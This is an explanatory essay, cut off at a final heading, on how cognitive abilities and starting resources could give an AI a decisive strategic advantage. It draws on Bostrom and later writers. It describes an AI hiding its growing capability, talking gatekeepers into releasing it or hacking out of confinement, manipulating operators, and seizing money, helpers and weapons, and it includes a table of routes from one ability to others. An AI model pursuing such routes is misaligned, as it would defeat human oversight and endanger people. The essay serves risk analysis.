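# Decisive strategic advantage from cognitive abilities and starting resources

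## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and which abilities are said to lead to it?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else large enough to let its holder take control of the world. In the debate about advanced artificial intelligence, people mostly use the term for an AI system, or for the company or state that controls one. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen once machines far outthink people. He defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination (p. 78).

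That wording applies to more than computers. A state with a new weapon could hold such an advantage, and "other advantages" could include money or allies. The advantage also depends on the period. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. According to the same entry, dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler may also have to be safe from every present or future attack.

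*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) includes this safety in its definition by requiring the holder to have effective countermeasures against all possible moves by its opponents. This is stricter than Bostrom's definition. For example, a state that could win a surprise war only if the other side was slow to disperse its forces might meet Bostrom's definition but would not meet this one.

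In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) adds a lower threshold to Bostrom's. He defines a major strategic advantage as one that is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning ten million deaths or more. An AI system that made a premature bid for power, killed hundreds of millions of people and then lost would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

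### Superintelligence and takeoff

Bostrom mostly has a superintelligence in mind as the holder of a decisive strategic advantage. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, uses the word for a general intellect far better than the best human minds at every kind of thinking that matters. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, summarizes the three forms it distinguishes in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on jobs that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond people in practice, much as people do work that is beyond other animals.

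Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to strongly superhuman AI. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by their length. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. As *Superintelligence 6*, the next post in Grace's series, sets out, he models the speed with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At the point Bostrom calls crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the effort. From then on, each improvement increases the effort available for the next one. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

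Grace called this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and did not think it held. She singled out the step before crossover, in which a project has to become its own main supplier of improvements. Most projects are far from doing so. For example, if Google's search engine became 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time, so the feedback would take a long time to have much effect.

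The length of a takeoff matters because the advantage depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead. A three-month lead would let the leader finish a week-long takeoff before the second project starts, but it would be small relative to a thirty-year takeoff. Bostrom argues on page 82 that even when the two takeoffs overlap, a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence if the takeoff is accelerating.

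A decisive strategic advantage requires more than capability. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, imagined an AI program whose copies could together do far more than the rest of humanity. If those copies worked for thousands of different owners, no one would have a decisive strategic advantage, because the copies would not act as a unit. She noted that new technologies usually end up spread among many owners like this.

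### Holding the advantage and using it

An agent with a decisive strategic advantage could try to turn the world into a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and was otherwise not visible. Bostrom also allowed for a moral code that enforces itself because everyone who follows it favors others who do. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

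A singleton can arise without anyone first gaining a decisive strategic advantage. For instance, states might agree to form one after a catastrophe. An actor can also have the advantage and not use it. The usual example is the United States after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. The United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin recognized that the Western side could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. The United States did not then impose a world order by force.

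It is hard to say whether the United States could have done so. In the discussion below Grace's post, one reader argued that attacking Soviet cities in the first year, then rapidly producing more bombs, could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and had good air defenses by 1945. Grace thought American domination was plausible, but that any small group inside the project would have struggled to take power for itself. If the holder of a decisive strategic advantage never uses it, there may be no way to confirm that it existed.

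On pages 87 to 89 of his book, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive strategic advantage, partly because it may be more willing to take risks. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a coin toss for double, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. An AI system that valued every additional unit of resources as much as the last would lack that reason for caution. Human conspirators also have to worry about betrayal, which may be less of a problem among copies of one program.

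The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could use it in ways that fall short of ordinary conquest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the holder forcibly stopping all other AI programs. That would remove the competitors most likely to catch up, but leave most of the world's institutions standing, at least at first.

### Why the book lists tasks instead of giving a score

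Bostrom argues that IQ is a poor measure of whether a machine has the abilities needed for a decisive strategic advantage (p. 93). Among people, a high IQ goes with success at school and in demanding jobs, so employers can learn something from a score, but no such link has been established for machines. If someone could establish that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, nobody would know from this what the system could do. It might not even have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since a bundle of special-purpose algorithms could be superb at test questions and useless at most other things. He thinks newer measures that cover machines as well as people might help science, but nobody could tell from a superhuman score which practical results the system could bring about.

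He therefore lists strategically important tasks and asks whether each system has the skills to succeed at them. The list also guards against picturing the machine as a brilliant but nerdy human, strong on logic and weak on people, a habit he criticizes in the same chapter. An AI system could have almost any profile of abilities, such as superhuman persuasion and mediocre engineering, or the reverse.

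The book still uses a single scale of intelligence in places. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three conceptions of intelligence in it: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a measurable quantity along one dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The takeoff equation depends on the second, because it describes how fast intelligence changes. Yet Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify, as Sebastian Benthall objects in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). This is a problem for the equation but less of one for the list of abilities, because one can test a system's skill at hacking or persuasion without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

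The list is Table 8 on page 94 of the book. A system that sufficiently excels at one of the six tasks has what Bostrom calls the corresponding superpower.

| Ability | Skills involved | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI; research on improving cognition; finding better ways for groups to form knowledge | The system can raise its own intelligence step by step |
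| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities, and analysis of how best to reach a distant goal | Reaching distant goals; overcoming intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modeling people and societies; manipulation; persuasive speech and writing | Recruiting human supporters; talking gatekeepers into releasing a confined system; steering states and organizations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems | Taking over computing power through the internet; escaping digital confinement; stealing money; seizing infrastructure or military robots |
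| Technology research | Designing and modeling advanced technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, and planning how to develop them | Building a powerful military force or a surveillance system; settling space with automated machines |
| Economic productivity | Whatever skills make intellectual work pay | Earning wealth to spend on influence, services and hardware |

The abilities on the list range from hacking, a fairly definite skill, to economic productivity, which covers nearly any office job. Bostrom did not present the list as complete. When Grace asked in *Superintelligence 8* what else might belong on it, one reader proposed research in new physics, whose usefulness would depend on what present theories are missing. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), who approach the subject as software engineers, assume in *Superintelligence Safety* that even some of these skills would let a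 system do substantial damage if it pursued its goal without moral constraint.

All six entries are abilities. Resources appear only in the table's last column, as things the system could earn, steal or build.

### Superpowers are relative

On page 104, Bostrom defines "sufficiently" good by comparison with other agents. He measures strategizing against strategic rivals, social manipulation against the people the system wants to influence, and hacking against the experts who defend computers. A system has the hacking superpower if it is highly skilled relative to those defenders. If they get equally good tools, it loses the superpower even though its own skill has not declined.

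For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, he sets a much higher threshold. An agent has one of these superpowers only if its capability substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilization combined. An AI system that did as much research as all the world's human scientists would still lack the technology research superpower if a rival system did the same.

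From this Bostrom infers that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at any time. This follows for the three abilities that he compares with the whole of civilization, because an agent that produces more than everyone else together produces more than half of the total, and two agents cannot both do that. The inference is weaker for the other three. Two AI systems could be equally good at hacking and both far better than any human defender, and whether either has the superpower would then depend on whether the other counts as a defender. The summary in *Superintelligence 8* leaves out this difference by applying the civilization-wide standard to all six abilities.

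In a guest contribution to Grace's post on decisive strategic advantage, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely, and added in the comments that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of total output. A reader objected that a team need not outproduce the whole economy to dominate it, since controlling a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough.

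The reader had a point that an economic superpower may be more than world domination requires. An agent that outproduces everyone else combined has nearly won already, so one could object that the definition assumes the conclusion. The harder cases are systems that start far below that level.

For those systems, the two most important questions are how abilities combine with starting resources and how little would be enough at the start. Starting resources are whatever a system controls at the outset: computing power, money, network access, human helpers, machinery or official authority. Skill at hacking might bring in money, but it is less clear how useful skill at designing weapons would be to a system without a factory. Bostrom's four-phase takeover story relies heavily on one ability supplying the others. He thought that very modest starting resources might be enough. More than a decade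 later, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists as open research questions what level of intelligence a decisive strategic advantage requires, whether cyberattacks would be sufficient, and whether a project could get there through persuasion and propaganda alone.

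## How can one ability obtain the others?

The claim that very modest starting resources might be enough depends on a distinction between what a system can do now and what it could eventually do. On page 58, Bostrom calls these its direct reach and its indirect reach. Indirect reach covers everything a system could do by first acquiring abilities or tools it lacks. For example, reading a Portuguese contract is within the indirect reach of someone who doesn't know the language but could take lessons or pay a translator. An AI system might likewise learn a missing ability or use its resources to make up for it.

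Bostrom introduces the idea to compare speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Their direct reaches may have no definite ranking, because each form is best at different work. But given time, any of them could develop the technology to create the other two, so their indirect reaches are equal. He adds that present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it can eventually build some form of superintelligence. Two agents can therefore have equal indirect reach even if one needs a week for a task and the other needs three centuries.

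He then applies the idea to the six abilities. A system skilled enough at intelligence amplification could build itself whatever mental skills it lacked, including empathy and political judgment (p. 92). A system skilled enough at strategizing might instead arrange matters so that human programmers and computer scientists chose to work on making it smarter (p. 95). On page 99 he pairs strategizing with social manipulation, which is more convincing than strategizing alone because a plan to attract researchers still requires someone to talk to them.

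Bostrom does not claim that an AI could use any one of the six superpowers to obtain the others. He can imagine a very large group of human-like minds with the economic productivity superpower but not the strategizing one, and an engineering AI that is superb at technology research but has no other skills. He doubts that such an engineering AI would achieve much. It would have to understand what its users wanted, predict how a design would behave in use, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

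He also suspects that building a machine with any one of the superpowers is "AI-complete", meaning roughly as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence. If he is right, a system with one superpower would probably be at least competent at the other five tasks from the start. That general competence, along with the first superpower, would help it obtain the others.

### The four phases

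The fullest account of how the abilities work together is the takeover story on pages 95 to 97. It has four phases.

Bostrom calls the opening phase pre-criticality. Researchers build a seed AI, an early system that can improve its own intelligence. The ability in use is intelligence amplification, but human programmers guide the system and at first do most of the work of improving it. People also supply the computers, electricity and salaries, which Bostrom's account leaves in the background.

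Recursive self-improvement begins at about the point of crossover, when the seed AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. The AI then takes over the work of intelligence amplification from them and uses this ability to develop the other five. By the end of this phase, the system is strongly superintelligent.

During covert preparation, the system uses strategizing to form a long-term plan, which might include hiding how capable it has become. If its developers have kept it on an isolated computer, it needs social manipulation or hacking to gain a network connection. It could then earn or steal money to buy computing power and data, and use human helpers, hired services or machines for physical work. The book's diagram of the phases puts economic productivity in brackets, perhaps because a system that can steal or persuade has less need to earn.

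Overt implementation starts once the system is strong enough to stop hiding. This phase relies mostly on technology research. The system might use a weapon it designed and put in place earlier, or build on such a scale that people lose their habitat. Bostrom also allows for routes that need no new weapon. The system could use social manipulation and hacking to take over political processes or existing weapons systems, though he thinks this may be unnecessarily slow.

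He warns readers not to dwell on the details, because a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any person could (pp. 97–99). This makes the story as a whole hard to test, but one can still check whether the system has what it needs at each step. It develops its missing abilities during recursive self-improvement, when it has only what its developers gave it, and acquires money, helpers and machinery later. Using one ability to develop another may take little more than computing power, but using an ability to get money or machinery requires some contact with the outside world.

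Self-improvement and learning other skills may not be entirely separate stages. In the discussion below Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, one reader suggested that a system should learn only what it needs for self-improvement until its design has settled, because it may have to learn everything again after a redesign. But the same reader thought that books would not be enough to learn the rest. Governments, armies and technology companies keep much of what they know to themselves, and a system might have to earn people's trust before it could learn from them. Earning trust and learning by trial and error would take time, and a rival project might take off in the meantime.

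### Human researchers as a substitute

In the story, everything passes through the system's own skill at intelligence amplification. People can do AI research too, however. Another participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* agreed that intelligence amplification looked like the most important superpower but argued that others might take its place:

- Very strong social manipulation could persuade human AI researchers to help.
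- A lot of money, combined with ordinary human persuasiveness, could probably do the same.
- Economic productivity or hacking could supply the money.
- Technology research could supply it too, if the system had some basic ability to deal with the economy.

The participant thought that none of this would take more than ordinary human strategy.

On this argument, many more starting points are viable, but progress is much slower. Hired researchers work at human speed, and other companies compete to hire them. A system that depended on them would in effect be running an AI company. It might well end up with a more capable successor, but its competitors might too.

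The same discussion also covered the limits of money. One reader feared that an AI trader would gather trillions of dollars and spend them on research into more general AI. Another replied that trading might bring in billions, but that the system would have to buy and run companies to go further. A third thought the world would close the electronic markets rather than let a single trader dominate them. An AI trader therefore needs management skill as well as trading skill, and it needs other people to keep trading with it.

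Persuasion can sometimes substitute for money. In *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2026) quotes an argument that cheap persuasive AI could help actors with few resources compete with richer ones. The examples are people who represent themselves in court, public defenders, small charities and grassroots activists. The argument assumes that the tool is widely available, in which case nobody would have the social manipulation superpower in Bostrom's sense. Still, it suggests that a poorly funded actor could win support it could not afford to buy.

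*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* takes the substitution much further, arguing that an AI system could back a human proxy, or more realistically several, and help them take over a country. It predicts that faster routes exist, but says this one is possible because people have taken over countries before. It considers the objection that Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte never fully took over because other people still constrained them. It replies that twentieth-century dictators had enough power to order people to build whatever their armies needed, and that Stalin got the atomic bomb.

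This is a fair answer to the objection, but it doesn't explain how the AI system would keep its influence over the proxy. Officials and factory managers would take their orders from the proxy, who would now command a state and have less need of help. The examples also include only people who succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often equally persuasive people tried and failed.

### Conversions as rules

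With so many possible substitutions, a single story can cover only a small fraction of them. Computer security specialists face a similar problem because an intruder can combine small steps in a huge number of ways. They use an attack graph, which maps the possible steps and shows which ones enable others. In *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, Morgan S (2026) proposes using the same method for AI, and separates a system's cognitive abilities from its starting physical position.

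The rules below apply that idea to the six abilities. They are illustrative and combine the uses Bostrom lists for each ability with the substitutions suggested in the discussion of his book. They leave out how long each step would take and whether anyone would notice it. A system that has the inputs for a rule could attempt the step but might fail.

| Starting point | What else it needs | What it could yield |
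|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A network link | Computing power and money |
| Economic productivity | A link to customers | Money |
| Money | A link to sellers and workers | Helpers, services and computing power |
| Social manipulation | A channel to people | Helpers, and the use of what they control |
| Intelligence amplification | Computing power and data | The other five abilities |
| Human AI researchers | Computing power and money | A more capable system |
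| Technology research | A channel to people who can build or buy | Machinery or money |

Strategizing has no row because it yields nothing without the others. It helps a system choose which steps to attempt and in what order.

Suppose a system is extremely good at hacking and has a network link but no other unusual ability. It can obtain computing power and money. It can then use the money and the link to recruit helpers, some of whom might be AI researchers, and researchers with enough computing power could build a more capable system. In theory, this starting point therefore leads to all six abilities.

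In practice, the system could stall early. If it cannot hold an ordinary business conversation or keep to a plan for months, it will not manage to recruit helpers with its money. It could use its computing power to run more copies of itself, but they would have the same weaknesses. If it does have ordinary social and planning skills, it stalls later, when its progress depends on how quickly the researchers work. The new system they build also might not share the original system's goals.

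Suppose a system is brilliant at technology research but has no way to communicate with anyone. None of the rules applies, so it stalls immediately, and more skill at research would not help. It might design an excellent battery, but nobody would see the design. It also could not run experiments to discover where its assumptions about the world are wrong.

Such a system might start by designing better computers for itself, but it would need a channel through which to order the first ones. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala calls this kind of process a speed explosion. An AI system designs faster hardware, runs on it, and then needs less time to design the next generation. He notes that the pace depends on how much the system needs people to make the hardware. A rapid speed explosion would therefore require largely automated manufacturing, which he thinks may already exist by then.

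Adding a user gives the system a channel but may not give it any power. The engineering AI that Bostrom imagines on page 94 turns a user's general description into designs for computers or weapons. The user can decide what to build, so any strategic advantage would go to the user, who might have no reason to share it. An internet connection would allow more, including the book's mail-ordered DNA scenario.

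Suppose a system excels at intelligence amplification and has some computing power and an operator who talks to it. It can begin to develop the other abilities straight away. These may include social manipulation, which it could use on the operator. What it gains depends on the operator's job and on whether the operator refuses. Someone who manages a large budget could provide money and staff, while someone who only types in questions and reads the answers has little to give.

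This system would stall if the next improvement required an experiment too large for its computers. If it got past that point, it would stall again when it needed more than the operator could or would provide, by which time it might have all six abilities and still control almost nothing.

### Where resources enter the growth equation

How far a self-improving system gets before it runs short of computing power depends on how quickly its improvements add up. In Bostrom's takeoff equation, that speed is optimization power (the effort put into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). On page 75 he splits optimization power into three parts:

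optimization power = effort from the system + effort from its project + effort from the rest of the world

Resources affect all of these. Before crossover, money pays for researchers and their equipment. The Manhattan Project is his example of a project with more of the relevant capability than the rest of the world combined, because it gathered a very large share of the best physicists at Los Alamos. After crossover, the effort the system can supply depends partly on how many copies can run and how fast, which both depend on computing power.

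Bostrom works through a simple case in which the system does all the work. Let I be its intelligence, and suppose that its optimization power is equal to I and that recalcitrance stays at a constant value k. Then:

dI/dt = I / k, which gives I = A·e^(t/k)

Here t is time and A is the level of intelligence at the start. The system's intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If these assumptions hold, a system that starts with a thousandth of another's intelligence is only about ten doublings behind. That is a delay of about ten minutes if each doubling takes a minute, or 15 years if each takes 18 months.

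His other case grows faster still. At first, a constant outside effort c doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months, and recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Once the system contributes as much effort as the people outside, the equation becomes:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system becomes a thousand times more capable in just under 18 months. The formula gives an infinite result at 18 months, but Bostrom says the assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner. He offers both cases only as illustrations.

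Both results depend on the assumed recalcitrance. If it instead rose in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty would cancel out the extra effort, and the system would improve at a steady rate and never take off. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He notes that very few people have tried to treat this formally. The equation cannot determine these returns, because anyone who uses it has to put in a value for them.

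Resources also affect recalcitrance. Bostrom considers how better algorithms, more content (what the system knows) and more hardware could make a system more capable. On page 71 he imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old does but reads at computer speed. Within weeks it could read everything in the Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent. It would need access to the library and enough memory to retain what it read.

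For hardware, he expects the difficulty to change over time (pp. 72–73). In the short term, twice the funding buys twice as many computers, which can run twice as many copies. Later, as AI systems take up more of the world's computing capacity, the price may rise. Later still, manufacturers build new factories and supply grows.

The cost also depends on the hardware the system starts on. Bostrom estimates that a million dollars could scale up a program that runs on a PC by a factor of thousands, but a program that needs a supercomputer would cost far more to scale. On page 77 he gives this as a reason not to rule out a slow takeoff, since a large project with expensive supercomputers might be the first to build a human-level machine.

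Today's frontier models are much closer to the supercomputer case. Companies train them in large data centers full of specialized chips. Smaller models can run on a PC, but running one copy of the most capable models takes more hardware than that, though far less than training them. If, for example, the hardware for one copy cost $300,000, hardware for a thousand copies would cost $300 million. But a data center that can train a model can also run many copies of it. That helps whoever controls the data center, whereas a copy running elsewhere would have to find its own hardware.

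A hardware overhang could also boost a takeoff. Sotala describes this as a situation in which computers are powerful enough to outdo the human brain, but nobody has the software to use them well. When someone finds the right algorithm, there is suddenly enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of AI systems. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* objected that the overhangs in hardware and content had probably been used up already, and that each could happen only once. They concluded that the argument for a fast takeoff must rest on a huge increase in optimization power.

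The objection has held up well for content, because developers already train their models on a large share of the public internet, so a new model is unlikely to make a sudden leap by reading it for the first time. Whether the objection holds for hardware depends largely on how much capacity is free when a system needs it. In another issue of his newsletter, Clark discusses a forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that demand from AI systems might make computing power ten or more times as expensive in the coming years. Bostrom expected a similar price rise after the initial period of easy scaling. At such prices, a system that had to buy its computing power would be bidding against the companies that run the other frontier models.

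## How much more does it take when others can resist?

A system that has to outbid companies for computing power already faces a mild form of opposition. Governments, armies and rival AI systems could resist much harder. Bostrom is probably right that an agent nobody opposes needs surprisingly little to end up controlling a large part of the universe, but his argument doesn't cover an agent that others resist.

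### The wise-singleton sustainability threshold

On page 100, Bostrom defines the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. A set of abilities exceeds it if a patient system with those abilities, and with a good understanding of what could wipe it out, would be able to settle and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe. The definition assumes that the system faces no intelligent opposition or competition.

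His first example is a superintelligence that controls a machine for building things atom by atom. If nobody opposes it, it can develop other technologies in whatever order is safest. Eventually it could launch a space probe that copies itself using material from asteroids and planets. One launch might be enough, because each copy would make more. At half the speed of light, the probes could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of range.

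The threshold itself is far lower than this. Bostrom thinks present-day humanity has the necessary abilities (p. 103). If people were united and patient, they could put off risky technologies such as synthetic biology and machine intelligence until they had improved education and collective decision-making. Natural disasters that could end the species are rare, so people would have time to go slowly. A wise singleton above the threshold will almost certainly keep gaining in capability, while a species that is below it but not about to die out needs luck to do so.

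Bostrom suggests that humans passed the threshold at least 20,000 years ago, when they had stone axes, bone tools and fire. He admits this sounds odd, since they had no realistic chance of forming a singleton. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader objected that people then were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to modern humans with the internet. Another replied that they had spread all over the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The reply fits Bostrom's definition better, because the threshold depends on where a starting position can eventually lead.

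A decisive strategic advantage may still be hard to gain when others can resist. Suppose everyone outside New Zealand disappeared, and its five million people were patient and careful. They would probably pass the threshold, even if they took thousands of years to build a spaceship. New Zealand has the same abilities today but no prospect of ruling the world, because other countries would act to stop it in the meantime.

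Bostrom allows for competitors when he defines superpowers relative to other agents. But he also says that in a world like ours, a limited superintelligence would need only an ordinary screen to pass the threshold, since it could use the screen to send instructions to a human accomplice. That example includes people who can help but, by definition, none who resist, whereas a real system would have to deal with both.

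### Catastrophe without victory

Opposition makes it much harder to take over the world, but it may not prevent a catastrophe. A "major strategic advantage", as Sotala defines it, requires only the power to cause a catastrophe.

*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* argues that it is a mistake to focus only on superintelligence. A superintelligence is worrying because, by assumption, it has the abilities needed for a takeover. A system that had those abilities but was mediocre at everything else would be worrying too. The paper calls these abilities crucial capabilities and concentrates on three that could cause major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

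The skill a system would need at any of these depends on its surroundings and its starting resources. For example, the better the world can defend itself against biological attack, the more skilled at biological warfare a system would have to be to pose a major risk. Sotala points out that someone of ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear arsenal. One reader concluded that making society less vulnerable in general, for instance to pandemics, would also reduce the risk from AI.

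Sotala argues that a system hostile to humans has less reason to wait until it is strong enough to win if other such systems exist, because the longer it prepares, the more likely it is that another will move first. Suppose a system would have a 10% chance of taking over if it acted today. After another year of preparation it would have a 60% chance, but there is a 90% chance that a rival will have taken over by then. Waiting gives it only a 6% chance overall, so it does better to act today. That attempt would probably fail, but it could still do catastrophic damage.

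A system might also act early because it aims for less than control of the world, such as enough independence to survive a takeover by a more powerful AI. Even a failed attempt could make the next one more dangerous. Sotala notes that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make it harder for countries to coordinate, just when another AI project was getting out of control.

Strong actors have a similar reason to hurry. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the opening post of a series on possible routes to world domination, suggests that an actor willing to use a decisive strategic advantage would take the first workable opportunity, because competitors might catch up while it waited for a better one.

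### How far ahead would the leader be?

Bostrom argues for a single winner by comparing the length of the takeoff with the leader's head start. To estimate the head start, he lists six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union (Box 5, pp. 80–82).

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
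| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The gaps are very approximate. For the fusion bomb, 36 months is the time until the Soviet Union tested a two-stage design in 1955; it had tested a simpler one in 1953. Three of the gaps are four months or less and the other three are at least three years, so the average of about 26 months is not typical of any of them.

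All six leads are longer than a takeoff of days or weeks, so Bostrom expects the leader to go through a fast takeoff alone. In his example of a takeoff lasting about a year, a system takes nine months to get from human level to crossover, where it starts doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months before the next, its rival is still three months short of crossover when the leader finishes. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to disable its competitors.

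He also considers whether rivals could copy the leader. In many of the historical races, the runner-up was helped by spies, published research and knowing that the goal was achievable. But a follower that falls too far behind may not be able to use what it learns. An AI system might also keep secrets better than a company, since it has no disgruntled employees. However, the leader's own government might tax it, break it up or take it over.

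None of the six leads resulted in world domination, including the 49 months in which only the United States had the atomic bomb. What a lead is worth depends on how much capability grows in the meantime. If it doubles at a steady rate, then:

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(lead / doubling time)

| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
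| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

So a four-month lead could mean being 26% more capable or 16 times more capable. The ratio stays the same as long as both sides keep doubling at the same steady rate. It grows if progress speeds up, as in Bostrom's one-year example, and shrinks if progress slows down.

The formula doesn't specify what the numbers measure. Sixteen times as many copies of a good researcher may be much less of a threat than one system whose designs nobody else can understand. It is also unclear whether a factor of 16 would be enough to beat everyone else combined.

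In late 2026 there is almost no gap between the two leading companies. Parekh (2026), in a November 26 newsletter post in *AI*, calls Anthropic and OpenAI neck and neck and gives them the same model score, 174. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match earlier scores of the best proprietary models. On December 3 the closest, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

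A 93-day lead means being about 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and about 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. But these comparisons cover only released models. Anthropic and OpenAI both have stronger unreleased models, and either company could be further ahead than its public models suggest. Two models with the same overall score can also differ a lot in particular abilities, such as hacking.

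### Could a slow takeoff still produce a winner?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He accepts Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still puts the chance of this at 30% or more. Many people think a slow takeoff rules out such an advantage because other projects would always be close behind.

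He argues by analogy with history, claiming that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead would have been enough then, when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough.

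Kokotajlo argues that a project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to the usual objection. In his simple model, each project publishes some of its innovations and hoards the rest. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project that has hoarded the most is ahead.

For example, suppose the leader makes 12 innovations a year, nine rivals make 10 each, and all of them publish half. That adds 51 public innovations a year. The leader can use those and the 6 it kept private, which makes 57, while each rival can use 56. The leader stays ahead even though its rivals together make 90 innovations a year.

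After five years, though, it has only 285 innovations to each rival's 280, a lead of less than 2%. Kokotajlo notes that the gap would grow much faster if each innovation also made a project better at innovating. That is plausible for AI research, but the size of the lead would then depend mostly on this feedback and only a little on hoarding.

Hoarding also requires secrecy. England tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs got the designs out. Kokotajlo thinks AI projects would do better, since a project leaks less than an entire economy. He doubts that leaks and spying would speed up 10 to 100 times along with everything else, because the people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He also thinks investors or governments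 would support a leading project for years while it sold little.

In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and the front-runner's one-year lead shrinks to six months. He equates that six-month lead with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster to match the 30 years in his historical claim. If it were 100 times faster, the current 93-day gap would equal about 25 years, and the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models would amount to almost nothing.

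The two companies also still sell access to their models, which accounts for much of the tens of billions of dollars they earn each year. But they could keep their best research secret, and a company with an unreleased model that greatly speeds up its own work would fit the scenario quite well.

Kokotajlo also considers whether the followers might unite and shut the leader out. He thinks sharing AI research would be harder than organizing a trade embargo, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also thinks a coalition that did succeed would be just another project, which could gain a decisive strategic advantage itself. This reply is weaker, because victory by a coalition of most of the world's governments would be very different from the outcome people fear, in which a single company or AI is in charge.

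The historical claim is also much more plausible for the time before large nuclear arsenals. The United States of 2015 had far better aircraft, sensors and computers than the Soviet Union of 1985, but it would still have had no reliable way to stop thousands of Soviet warheads, many of them on submarines.

### Rivals that can steal, strike or retaliate

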